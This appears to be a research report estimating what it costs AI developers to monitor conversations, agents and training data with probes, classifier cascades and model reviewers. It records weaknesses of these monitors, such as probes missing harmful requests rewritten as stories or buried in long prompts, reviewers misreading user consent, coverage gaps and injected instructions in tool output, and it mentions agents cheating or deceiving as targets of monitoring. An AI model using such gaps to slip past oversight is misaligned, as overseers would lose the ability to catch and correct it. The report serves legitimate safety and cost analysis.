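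If the original pair of classifiers added 23.7%, the new system should add 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%. This agrees with Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which puts the overhead at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The developer that spent $23.7 million on the original pair would spend about $830,000 on the new system.

The calculation is approximate because the guarded models differ. Anthropic measured the 23.7% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the comparison, the old pair guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the next two systems guarded Opus 4, and the last one guarded Sonnet 4.5. The same monitor adds a larger percentage to the compute of a smaller model. If Sonnet 4.5 used a third as much compute per token as Opus 4, a 1% overhead on Opus 4 would be 3% on Sonnet 4.5.

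The newest system refuses about a third less than Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old pair of classifiers, which refused 0.073% of real traffic. Anthropic reports a larger drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The two systems in between refused even less than the newest one.

The evidence that the newest system is safer is also limited. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries, after an estimated 1,736 hours of work. At the old pair's rate, we would expect them to find 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic had also changed the rewards and half of the questions in the meantime. The results suggest that the system protects about as well as its predecessors with far less computation, but they don't establish that it protects better.

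### Google's probes for Gemini

Other developers have also found that probes are cheap but not always reliable. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognize requests for help with hacking. Unlike Anthropic's system, these probes checked only what users sent to the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a Gemini model read the same prompts.

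*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) puts the saving at a factor of about a million. The factor depends on the probe's design and the size of the monitor it replaces. The paper's probe read only one layer of the guarded model. In Anthropic's example, a probe that read one layer would need about 8,000 FLOPs per token, a millionth of what the separate monitor needs. The exact factor hardly matters for a developer's budget, because nearly all the remaining cost comes from the conversations that the probe passes on.

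In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, the probe passed prompts with low scores, flagged those with high scores and sent the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. To compare methods, they combined all types of error into one number, in which flagging an ordinary harmless prompt counted ten times as much as missing an attack. The cascade did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the cascade may be only about as good as Flash, but it would still be much cheaper.

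McKenzie and colleagues saved much less with their cascade, which was designed to detect conversations where a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. It matched a separate monitor at a third to a half of the cost. In one case, the separate monitor still had to process the 40% of conversations that the probe classified with the least confidence.

When the probe is nearly free, the saving is simply one divided by the escalation rate:

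| Escalation rate | How many times cheaper than checking everything |
|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 5.5% | 18 |
| 2% | 50 |

By this rule, a fifty-fold saving means that Flash did only 2% of the work it would have done alone. Kramár and colleagues also describe a setting that sent 8% of prompts to Flash, which by the same rule would give a 12.5-fold saving if those prompts were of average length. The escalation rate depends on how well the probe separates harmful from harmless conversations, so a developer with a poor probe needs more compute for the next stage.

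A developer can't leave every decision to the probe. When McKenzie and colleagues set their monitors to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe found 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model found 55%. They conclude that neither would be good enough where a flag directly affects the user. A single word could also mislead the probe, which flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit but not the same question without the word "emergency".

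### Long texts and determined attackers

Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, enough for several complete software projects. Kramár and colleagues placed harmful requests inside such prompts. A simple probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks, because a few harmful sentences barely change an average over a million tokens.

Using the highest scores instead of the average created the opposite problem. One such probe caught every attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, because a text of that length almost always contains something that looks suspicious.

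The probe the team chose for further tests averages its scores over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the same prompts as text, missed 6% and flagged 0.7%.

Training a probe on long texts also worked, but it increased the cost of training 22-fold. The activations for so much text do not fit in the chips' memory, so the computer has to keep moving them in and out. The better design avoided this expense, but to find it the team had to compare many designs, training each one 100 times from different random starting points. The team also had an AI system generate and test about 2,500 more designs. A small developer could now use the published designs without repeating the search.

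Attackers who adapt to the defence remain a problem. When Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite harmful requests as parts of a story, their chosen probe missed 42% of them, while Flash missed 21% and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a monitor, missed 34%. On jailbreaks that were already public, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. The team warns that its methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. A developer worried about skilled attackers may therefore have to escalate more traffic or use a larger monitor for the traffic it escalates, either of which would raise the cost.

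Google has nonetheless put probes for hacking requests into Gemini.

### OpenAI's biology monitor

OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5, which Cunningham and colleagues compare with their own, starts differently, with a small, fast classifier that decides only whether a text is about biology. It runs further checks, which use more compute, only when necessary.

A topic is probably easier to recognize than a disguised attack. But a filter for biology also escalates homework about cells and questions about houseplants, so its escalation rate is roughly the share of traffic that concerns biology. That share is probably low for a general chatbot and very high for a product sold to biologists.

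OpenAI has since adopted probes too. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as the lowest layer of the system that monitors the company's internal use of its models. The next two layers are a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

### What the FLOP count misses

Probes slow a model down by more than the share of computation they add. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, using Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. Their probe for hacking has about 350,000 parameters, and Beam uses 23 billion for each token. Computation is usually estimated as proportional to the number of parameters used, so the probe should add about 0.0015%.

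The team ran Beam on four chips with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared one of these chips, Beam's output fell by 4.8%, about 3,000 times the loss expected from the FLOP count. The median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, partly because the system held back each token until the probe had scored it.

The team then gave the probe its own chip, and output fell by only 0.6%. But the developer pays for five chips instead of four, so output per chip falls by about 20%. Sharing chips is clearly cheaper for a single server, but a provider with many servers might be able to spread the cost of one extra chip over several of them.

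The delay probably comes from scheduling the probe's work and waiting for its scores, rather than from reading the activations. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), capturing the activations of one layer in a model with 7 billion parameters added 0.067% to the processing time for eight simultaneous requests, not counting the time to run the probe itself.

Connecting a probe to a real service also takes skilled engineering. To use the chips efficiently, the software that runs a model mixes tokens from many users in a single pass, so the probe has to match each activation to the right conversation. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents a tool that does this, but developers must supply their own trained probes. In their tests, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were.

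Anthropic's figure of roughly 1% probably leaves out any slowdown its probe causes in the guarded model, since the larger classifier alone accounts for the reported computation. If Anthropic's probe slowed the model as much as Reflection AI's did on a shared chip, the true overhead would be closer to 6%.

### From one kind of harm to many

The 1% also covers only one area of harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers may want to monitor for hacking, fraud and other misuse too. We can estimate the extra compute by assuming that each new area has its own probe, which escalates 5.5% of traffic.

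The result depends on how a developer handles escalated conversations. If it trains a separate large classifier for each area, the computation multiplies. It could instead train one large classifier on all the rules, which would read each escalated conversation once, even if several probes had flagged it. On the figures above, running this classifier on all traffic would add about 15% to the guarded model's computation.

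| Areas monitored | Overhead with separate classifiers | Overhead with one shared classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | 8% | 7% |
| 20 | 17% | 10% |

The last column assumes that the probes flag conversations independently. If the same conversations tend to trigger several probes, sharing a classifier saves more. With 20 separate classifiers, the cascades would use slightly more computation than one shared classifier that read everything. The estimate also assumes that one classifier can apply 20 sets of rules as accurately as one set, which Anthropic has not tested.

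Escalation rates will also vary by area and customer. Hacking requests look much like ordinary programming requests, so a coding service may have to escalate a large share of its traffic. If a weapons probe escalated half of the conversations on a chatbot sold to biologists, the overhead for that area alone would be nearly 8%.

The size of the guarded model matters even more. The estimates above imply that the large classifier needs about 15% as much computation as the model it guards. A developer whose own model is no larger than the classifier would have an overhead of 5.5% for one area and 43% for ten, even with a shared classifier. It could choose a smaller classifier, but it would then probably catch fewer attacks or refuse more harmless requests.

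Refusals also add up. If each area led to refusals on 0.05% of traffic, ten areas would lead to refusals on up to 0.5%. That upper limit exceeds the 0.38 percentage points that Anthropic set out to reduce in its first system, although some of these refusals would be justified.

### The fixed cost of each new area

The hacking probe gives an idea of how much data a new area needs. Alfano and colleagues used about 52,000 conversations with AI agents, divided into more than a million labelled passages. The probe's accuracy was still improving when they ran out of data.

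A language model produced the labels by reading each passage with the text before it and judging it several times. The conversations average about 40,000 tokens, so a typical passage has perhaps 20,000 tokens before it. Judging a million passages once would mean processing about 20 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, each round of judgements would cost about $20,000, or less if the provider stores and reuses text it has already processed.

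Getting the activations is much cheaper. Running all the training conversations through Beam once takes about 10²⁰ FLOPs. At the speed of the training runs in *Deep Ignorance*, this is less than 50 chip-hours, or about $150.

The difference matters because a probe works only with the model it was trained on. A developer that releases a new model has to repeat the cheap steps, collecting activations and training the probe, but it can keep the labels. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe partly on conversations that other models had produced. The developer therefore has to do the expensive labelling only once for each area of harm, unless the rules change.

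The data can make up for the probe's small size. When both monitors were set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the hacking probe found 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large general-purpose model reading the text, found 72.7%. The language models had an advantage on single questions when false positives had to be rare. At the stricter of two settings, Kimi K3 flagged 0.13% of harmless security questions, while the probe flagged 2% but also caught more of the harmful ones.

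A developer can train a useful probe without a million labelled passages. McKenzie and colleagues first trained their probe on conversations written by GPT-4o, then added examples from the kinds of text they wanted to monitor. As few as 32 of these examples improved the probe significantly. With more of them, it outperformed the best language model they tested, which had received only written instructions.

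## What does it cost to check what AI agents do?

Anthropic's latest system for checking conversations adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, because a probe clears nearly all of the traffic. Checking agents usually costs more. A coding agent may take a hundred actions in one session, and whether an action is dangerous often depends on what came before it. For example, deleting a folder can do serious harm if the agent only guessed that the user wanted it deleted. A monitor therefore needs the earlier part of the session, and may have to reread it at every review.

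### Rereading the transcript

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, and each one adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript, the record of everything that the user, the agent and its tools have written. A monitor that reads the complete transcript at every action processes 1,000 tokens at the first review, 2,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last. In total it reads:

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens

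That is about fifty times the length of the session. Doubling the number of actions would quadruple the total to 20 million.

Caching, or storing processed text for reuse, avoids most of this work, because only the new tokens have to go through the whole network at each review. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model, at $2 per million input tokens, or $2.50 if the customer wants them stored for five minutes. Reading a million stored tokens costs $0.10. At these prices, caching cuts the cost of the 100 reviews from $10.10 to about $0.75, with $0.25 paid to store 100,000 new tokens and about $0.50 to reread 4.95 million.

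The saving depends on how long the agent pauses between steps. If it waits ten minutes for a test to finish, the stored text expires and the monitor has to process the whole transcript again. Storing the text for an hour avoids this but costs $4 per million tokens instead of $2.50.

The agent also rereads the transcript before each action, so caching reduces its bill too. Suppose the agent is Claude Opus 5.5, which costs twice as much as Sonnet 5.5, and it writes 200 of the 1,000 tokens in each step. The agent costs $0.99 for rereading, $0.50 for storing new text and $0.40 for writing. That totals $1.89, and the monitor adds 39% to it.

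### Estimating the overhead

A developer can reduce this overhead by reviewing fewer actions, showing the monitor less text or using a cheaper monitor. A rough estimate is:

overhead ≈ share of steps reviewed × share of transcript shown × (monitor's price ÷ agent's price) + cost of the monitor's reasoning

The last term is the cost of the reasoning the monitor writes before its verdict, as a share of the agent's bill. A one-word verdict alone costs almost nothing. But if Sonnet 5.5 wrote 500 tokens of reasoning at each of the 100 reviews, it would add $0.50, about a quarter of what the agent costs.

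The table compares the estimate with the cost of the example session at Anthropic's prices, assuming caching and no reasoning by the monitor. The last row includes no caching because the monitor reads the transcript only once.

| Actions reviewed | Transcript shown | Monitor's price relative to agent's | Rough estimate | At Anthropic's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | All | Equal | 100% | 79% |
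| All 100 | All | Half | 50% | 39% |
| 30 | All | Half | 15% | 21% |
| 30 | A tenth | Half | 1.5% | 2% |
| 1, at the end | All | Equal | 1% | 21% |

The estimate assumes a review costs the same as a step by the agent, which is wrong when reviews are rare. With caching, the first reading of a text costs at least 20 times as much as each later one, and even a monitor that reviews a single action must read everything once. Reviewing fewer actions therefore saves less than the estimate suggests, while showing the monitor less text reduces the cost proportionally.

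Using a much cheaper model as the monitor also reduces the cost. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs one-fortieth as much as Opus 5.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and an eighth as much for longer ones. It could read the complete transcript at all 100 reviews for about 3% of the agent's bill. The drawback is that its reviews would be worse. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that more powerful models were better both at detecting risks and at working out what the user wanted.

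A good monitor may cost more per token than a cheap agent. If Claude Sonnet 5 checked an agent based on Haiku 5.5, the monitor's input price would be 20 times the agent's. Thirty reviews of a tenth of the transcript would then add about 75% to the cost, compared with 2% in the table. As with conversations, the overhead is highest for developers whose own models are small.

### Claude Code's auto mode

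Auto mode, the monitor in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, first uses ordinary software to decide which actions need review. Reading files and searching text cannot change anything, so the agent can do both without review. It can also make edits inside the user's project and run commands the user has approved in advance, although Anthropic suspends approvals broad enough to let the agent run any program. Other shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a classifier, which was based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the system. The 30 reviews in the table are a guess at how many actions would reach the classifier in a typical session.

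The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This removes most of the text, since one command can produce pages of output. It also keeps the agent from talking the classifier into approving something. When Anthropic included the omitted text, the classifier used more compute and did worse on a test set of dangerous actions. Anthropic also tested a version that received only the commands, which missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

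Tool output still needs to be checked, because a web page or file may contain instructions meant to hijack the agent. This output is the longest text to be monitored, and Anthropic checks it with a probe, the monitor that uses the least compute. If the probe finds something suspicious, Anthropic warns the agent.

The classifier itself works in two stages, much like the cascades for conversations. In the first, it writes a single token, yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. Only if it decides to block does the same model look at the action again and reason before it gives a verdict. The two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so the second stage can reuse nearly all the stored text. Anthropic measured the errors after each stage:

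| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Nearly all real actions are harmless, so only about 8.5% are escalated for the classifier to reason about. In the earlier example, this would reduce the cost of reasoning from $0.50 to about $0.04.

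The second stage also lets more dangerous actions through, because auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it. Dropping the second stage would block more dangerous actions and save the compute it uses. But the first stage alone would block one in twelve harmless actions, and the agent could easily use more compute looking for other approaches than the second stage does.

The 17% is uncertain because it corresponds to nine misses in only 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 30%. (The 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases, so it may be an average over several runs.) The sample is small because Anthropic could use only real sessions in which an employee had refused an action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic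 tried to correct this by rewording the instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

More information about the agent's surroundings did help. After Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, Anthropic began giving the classifier facts such as whether a code repository is public. The classifier then missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%. Such facts take only a few tokens, and ordinary software can collect them.

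Agents that delegate work need more reviews. When Claude Code hands part of a task to another agent, the classifier checks the assignment beforehand, each action that needs a review, and the whole list of actions at the end. Handing parts of a job to ten other agents therefore adds 20 reviews, even if the number of actions stays the same.

### Who pays for the classifier

Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's tokens in August 2026. At the time, it said the classifier added a small number of tokens per action, but didn't give a percentage. It also planned to drop the charge within about a month for Enterprise customers and for customers who use Claude through the API or a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google.

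In late November these customers still paid in some cases, because separate calls to the classifier count toward their token usage, according to *permission modes*, part of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code. But Anthropic's servers could by then review actions as part of the agent's own requests, which leaves no separate calls to charge for. Whether a customer benefits depends on the software version and on how the company connects to the model. Some companies route their traffic through their own gateway, and if it drops the review results, Claude Code goes back to separate calls.

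Monitoring uses compute even when the customer doesn't pay for it. Anthropic can cover the cost from subscriptions, but a small firm that builds its own coding agent on Anthropic's API has to pay list price for every token its monitor reads and decide whether to pass the cost on to customers.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit the project's files but cannot reach the network or change the rest of the computer. Actions inside the sandbox don't need review. When Codex requests an action outside it, a feature called Auto-review passes the request to another model, which approves or refuses it.

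Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. If people had approved the requests themselves, Codex would have interrupted them 720 times. The team warns that the proportions depend on the kind of work and how the user has set up the sandbox.

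The reviewer in this test was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to reason only briefly. It receives a shortened transcript that includes messages, commands and relevant tool output, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. It can also look things up, though it rarely does.

We can estimate the overhead roughly by applying Anthropic's prices to the example session. We assume that the reviewer costs as much per token as the agent, reviews seven of the 100 actions and sees a transcript containing a fifth of the full text. The overhead would then be about 6% if the cached text were always available, and 17% if it had expired before each review. The text is more likely to expire here than in auto mode because reviews are further apart. The reviewer's reasoning would add a few percent more, depending on how much it writes.

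Trębacz and colleagues measured how many dangerous actions the reviewer stopped in several tests:

| Test | Share stopped |
|---|---|
| Agent goes further than the user wanted | 90.3% |
| Hidden instructions try to make the agent run an attacker's code, reveal secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench, counted as stopped if the reviewer refuses any action in the session | 96.1% |

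When the team also counted hidden instructions to delete or alter data, the 99.3% figure fell to 90.2%, although they considered most of the additional misses too minor to matter. They used synthetic cases because real traffic contains few dangerous actions. Anthropic's classifier stopped 94% of synthetic data leaks but only 83% of real dangerous actions, so OpenAI's reviewer may also do worse on real mistakes than on these tests.

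The reviewer rarely blocks actions. It approved 99.1% of the requests that users themselves had approved. Since most actions never reach it, 99.93% of all actions went ahead.

The model behind these results may have since been replaced. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.4 from Codex at the end of August 2026 for people who sign in with a ChatGPT account. Reviews are free for these users and don't count toward usage limits, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*.

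In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a question on OpenAI's forum, a surprised customer reports that the reviewer accounted for far more of their company's 12,092 turns in one month than the models the company had chosen. This is a single case with an unknown setup. It doesn't contradict the snapshot, because one agent turn can include many actions and so trigger several reviews. Most reviews are probably short, so their share of the tokens may be much smaller than their share of the turns.

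OpenAI advises customers to reduce the number of reviews by adjusting the sandbox. They can add folders that the agent needs, or permit exact commands such as the one that runs a project's tests. Somebody has to spend time writing each rule, but the rule then saves a review every time it is used. This replaces a variable cost with a fixed one, which is worthwhile for a company that runs thousands of sessions but perhaps not for one that runs a few dozen. Anthropic gives a similar reason for not relying on sandboxes alone, which is that somebody has to configure each new thing the agent should be able to do.

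### Reading everything with the strongest model

OpenAI checks its own staff's agents far more thoroughly than its customers' agents. In March 2026 it announced that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model. The monitor receives everything the agent read and did, along with the reasoning the agent wrote before acting. People review the more serious cases within 30 minutes. Unlike Auto-review, the system mostly finds problems after they happen.

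OpenAI also has several monitors check the same session, including older models, in case the newest model tends to overlook misbehaviour by a copy of itself. Using an older model does not necessarily save money. Anthropic charges $15 per million input tokens for Opus 4.1 and $4 for the newer Opus 5.5.

The announcement gave no cost, but the example session of 100 actions provides a rough range. One reading of the whole transcript at the end, by a monitor with the same price as the agent, adds 21% to the session's cost. This share would fall from 40% for a session of 10 actions to 10% for one of 300, because the agent rereads the transcript at every step while the monitor reads it once. Three monitors would add 63% to the example session. Since nobody is waiting for the verdict, the developer could run them whenever chips are free. Anthropic charges half price for work that can wait, which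 would bring the three monitors down to about 32%.

The overhead is larger in FLOPs than in dollars. With caching, the agent and an equally large monitor each process the 100,000 tokens once, so one complete reading adds about 100% to the agent's compute. The monitor costs less than the agent in dollars because it mostly reads, at a fifth of the price of writing, and avoids the charge for rereading stored text at every step. The overhead of a single monitor could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 100%, depending on the session's length and whether it is measured in dollars or FLOPs.

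In August 2026, when it paused some of its training, OpenAI put the overhead of its newer monitoring at about 20%, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If that is a share of the monitored agents' compute, it is close to the compute needed for a single complete reading. If it is a share of a larger total, such as all of the company's training and research, the monitoring would use much more compute. Either way, the figure is far above the 1% that Anthropic reports for checking conversations about weapons.

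Complete coverage is also hard to achieve. For three weeks that summer, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, examined the system from inside OpenAI. One of Rein and Kaufman's main questions in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) was what share of agent traffic the system monitors. They estimated roughly 75% to 94%, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). OpenAI's earlier figure of 99.9% was for coding traffic, while theirs covers internal agents in general, and OpenAI was already expanding the system when they arrived. If the remaining traffic costs as much to monitor as the rest, including it would raise the bill by 6% to 33%.

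The cost of monitoring also grows with the use of agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. The value of this use at API prices has recently been doubling about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. At an overhead of 20%, $1 million of agent use needs $200,000 of monitoring. After six doublings, $64 million of use would need $12.8 million of monitoring. The company would also have 64 times as many alerts for people to review, unless its monitors became more selective.

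A developer can also check the finished work instead of the individual steps. At OpenAI, a model reviews every pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code). Many actions go into one pull request, so this takes far fewer reviews than checking each action. But each review can take more computation because the reviewer can open other files and run the code, which made it more accurate than when it read only the change. OpenAI tuned the reviewer to raise few false alarms so that engineers would lose little time to it. A review at this stage can catch bad code before it goes into use, but it comes too late to stop an agent from deleting a database while it works.

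### The monitorability tax

The agent can do some of the computation needed for oversight, instead of the monitor. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. A monitor that reads this reasoning may find a plan to cheat on a test even when the final answer looks fine. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent deceived the user.

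The company tested this in 24 environments. In some, the researchers made a change, such as adding a hint to a question, and checked whether the monitor could tell from the reasoning that the change had influenced the answer. In others, the monitor had to work out which of several known methods the model had used, or whether it had cheated. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that read only actions and answers. Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer.

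OpenAI then trained a series of models of different sizes, the largest using about a hundred times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. It ran each model with different amounts of reasoning and compared their monitorability at the same level of ability in mathematics, science and programming. A small model that reasoned at length could often match the ability of a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. But it needed more computation to do so, and OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax. OpenAI also uses the term for the slight loss of ability a developer may have to accept when choosing the small model.

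Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters solves a task after 2,000 tokens of reasoning, and a model with 25 billion parameters needs 12,000 tokens to do as well. The small model has a quarter of the parameters but writes six times as many tokens, so it uses 1.5 times as much compute. The tax is 50%, not counting the compute used by the monitor. The monitor also has six times as much reasoning to read, and the user has to wait while the model writes it.

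The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the general pattern. The tests of ability also resembled the tasks the models had trained on, so the trade-off could differ for other kinds of work.

Developers may be able to pay for extra reasoning only when they need it. In a preliminary experiment, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". Reading the reasoning behind the replies made the models easier to monitor, especially when they had reasoned little at first. Reading only the replies helped less. A developer could ask such questions only in suspicious sessions, as in a cascade.

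OpenAI also found that spending more compute on a monitor's thinking improved it faster when the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought than when it saw only the agent's actions. Some providers do not show customers their models' full reasoning. A firm that builds an agent on such a model can monitor only the agent's actions, and may need more compute than the provider to catch the same share of problems.

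## What does the whole bill come to for large and small developers?

The overheads so far range from about 1% of the cost of serving conversations to about 80% for an expensive monitor that reads an agent's whole session before every action. To calculate the total cost, we also need to know what a developer spends on computing and what it pays the people who write the rules, test the monitors and handle the alerts.

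### Costs that hardly shrink with the developer

Most of these costs are salaries. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues on Anthropic's probe system has 29 authors, and its list of contributions is a rough guide to the team such a system needs. Three people developed the probes and another three worked on the larger classifiers, but fourteen worked on the software that runs them in the live service. Three others handled red-teaming with help from HackerOne, a company that organizes paid attacks on its clients' systems. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also attacked versions of the system, and a small developer might not be able to arrange such tests.

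Many of the 29 probably had other duties. If they each spent a quarter of a year on the system, it took about seven person-years.

We base our salary estimates on MiniMax, a Chinese company that trains and sells its own models. It had 568 employees at the end of June 2026 and had spent $68.9 million on them over the previous six months, including share-based pay, according to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). That is about $243,000 per person per year. We use $250,000 for the smaller firms and assume that a frontier laboratory pays twice as much.

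We also assume $150 an hour for a red-teamer, $100,000 a year for a reviewer and $300,000 a year for outside audits. At $150 an hour, the 1,736 hours that red-teamers spent on Anthropic's system would cost about $260,000, not counting prizes. MiniMax released a new language model in the first half of 2026 and a video model shortly afterwards, so we allow for two rounds of red-teaming a year.

The table gives yearly costs for one area of harm, in thousands of dollars:

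| Cost | Basis | Frontier laboratory | Mid-sized developer | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules and labelling examples | Two people (assumed) and $200,000 of data, as for WMDP | 1,200 | 700 | 50 |
| Building, calibrating and updating monitors | Seven person-years (working time assumed) | 3,500 | 1,750 | 125 |
| Red-teaming | 1,736 hours, twice a year | 520 | 520 | 15 |
| Human review | Five people (assumed) | 500 | 500 | 50 |
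| Secure logs | One engineer (assumed) | 500 | 250 | 25 |
| Outside audits | Assumed | 300 | 300 | 50 |
| Total | | 6,520 | 4,020 | 315 |

The start-up's costs are all assumptions. The start-up builds on another firm's model, and we assume that firm already checks for weapons. The start-up therefore needs only rules for its own product, half a year of an engineer's time and 100 hours of red-teaming.

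Five reviewers are just enough to keep one person on duty around the clock, and they could not look at every refusal. A reviewer who works 1,800 hours a year costs about 93 cents a minute. Anthropic's probe system refuses 0.05% of traffic, so reviewing each refusal for a minute would add about 0.05 cents to the average exchange. If an exchange costs half a cent to serve, that is 9% of the serving cost, or nine times what the monitor adds.

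Developers will therefore review only a sample. On the same assumptions, five people could check about 6% of the refusals at the mid-sized developer described below. The frontier laboratory would need about 170 people, at $17 million a year, to check the same share. Hiring more people may not solve the problem. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of analysts suffer from burnout.

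Srikumar and Nguyen also think that recording every model call and reasoning step would be impractically expensive. Storage would probably be a small part of that expense. A developer that serves 180 trillion tokens a year would produce about 720 terabytes of text, which would cost about $170,000 to store for a year at an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte per month. But searching the logs and controlling who can read them takes skilled staff. Srikumar and Nguyen add that the records of one agent's work are often spread over several companies that don't share them.

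### What three firms spend on computing

We base our estimate for the frontier laboratory on Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent $5.6 billion of that in the second quarter, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). For all of 2025, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites a reported $6.8 billion for cloud computing. Doubling the 2026 half-year figure gives $17.9 billion and quadrupling the quarterly figure gives $22.4 billion, so we use $20 billion a year.

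OpenAI spends even more. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified in May that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing this year (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026)).

Only part of this money pays for serving customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports an estimate that serving made up less than a third of Anthropic's bill. The research firm Sacra projects that OpenAI will spend $14.1 billion on serving in 2026, which is 28% of Brockman's figure. We assume 30%, so the frontier laboratory spends $6 billion on serving and $14 billion on research and training.

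We base the mid-sized developer on MiniMax, which spent $296.9 million on research and development in the first half of 2026 and $95.8 million on the cost of sales, which we treat as spending on serving. If all its employees worked in research, their pay would leave about $228 million of the research budget for computing and other expenses. Adding the spending on serving and doubling the total to cover a full year gives about $650 million, 30% of it for serving. Some of this money will have gone to expenses other than computing, so we use $600 million, including $180 million for serving.

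MiniMax is not unusual for its size. Its Chinese competitor Zhipu, also called Z.ai, spent RMB 2.13 billion (about $296 million at the average exchange rate for 2025) on research and development in the same six months, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

The cost of the training filter depends on the cost of the final training run, which is a small part of R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final run accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. We use 10% for the frontier laboratory and 20% for the mid-sized developer, which puts their final training runs at $1.4 billion and $84 million.

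For the start-up, we assume a bill of $2 million a year for another firm's model, all of it for serving.

### The bill in three versions

The estimate compares three designs for the monitors, with these overheads:

| Check | Cascade with probes | Small monitor on everything | Strong monitor on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (share of final training cost) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Conversations (share of their serving cost) | 1% | 15% | 100% |
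| Agents (share of their serving cost) | 2% | 40% | 80% |

The first two filter figures apply to models with 70 to 400 billion parameters. The 0.01% figure is for a small classifier that reads only documents containing suspicious terms, and the 0.1% figure is for one that reads every document. The 15% figure for conversations is the estimated cost of running Anthropic's larger classifier on all traffic. For agents, the cheapest design reviews 30 actions out of 100 and shows the monitor a tenth of the transcript. In the other two designs, the monitor reads the whole transcript before every action. Its price per token is half the agent's in one design and the same as the agent's in the other.

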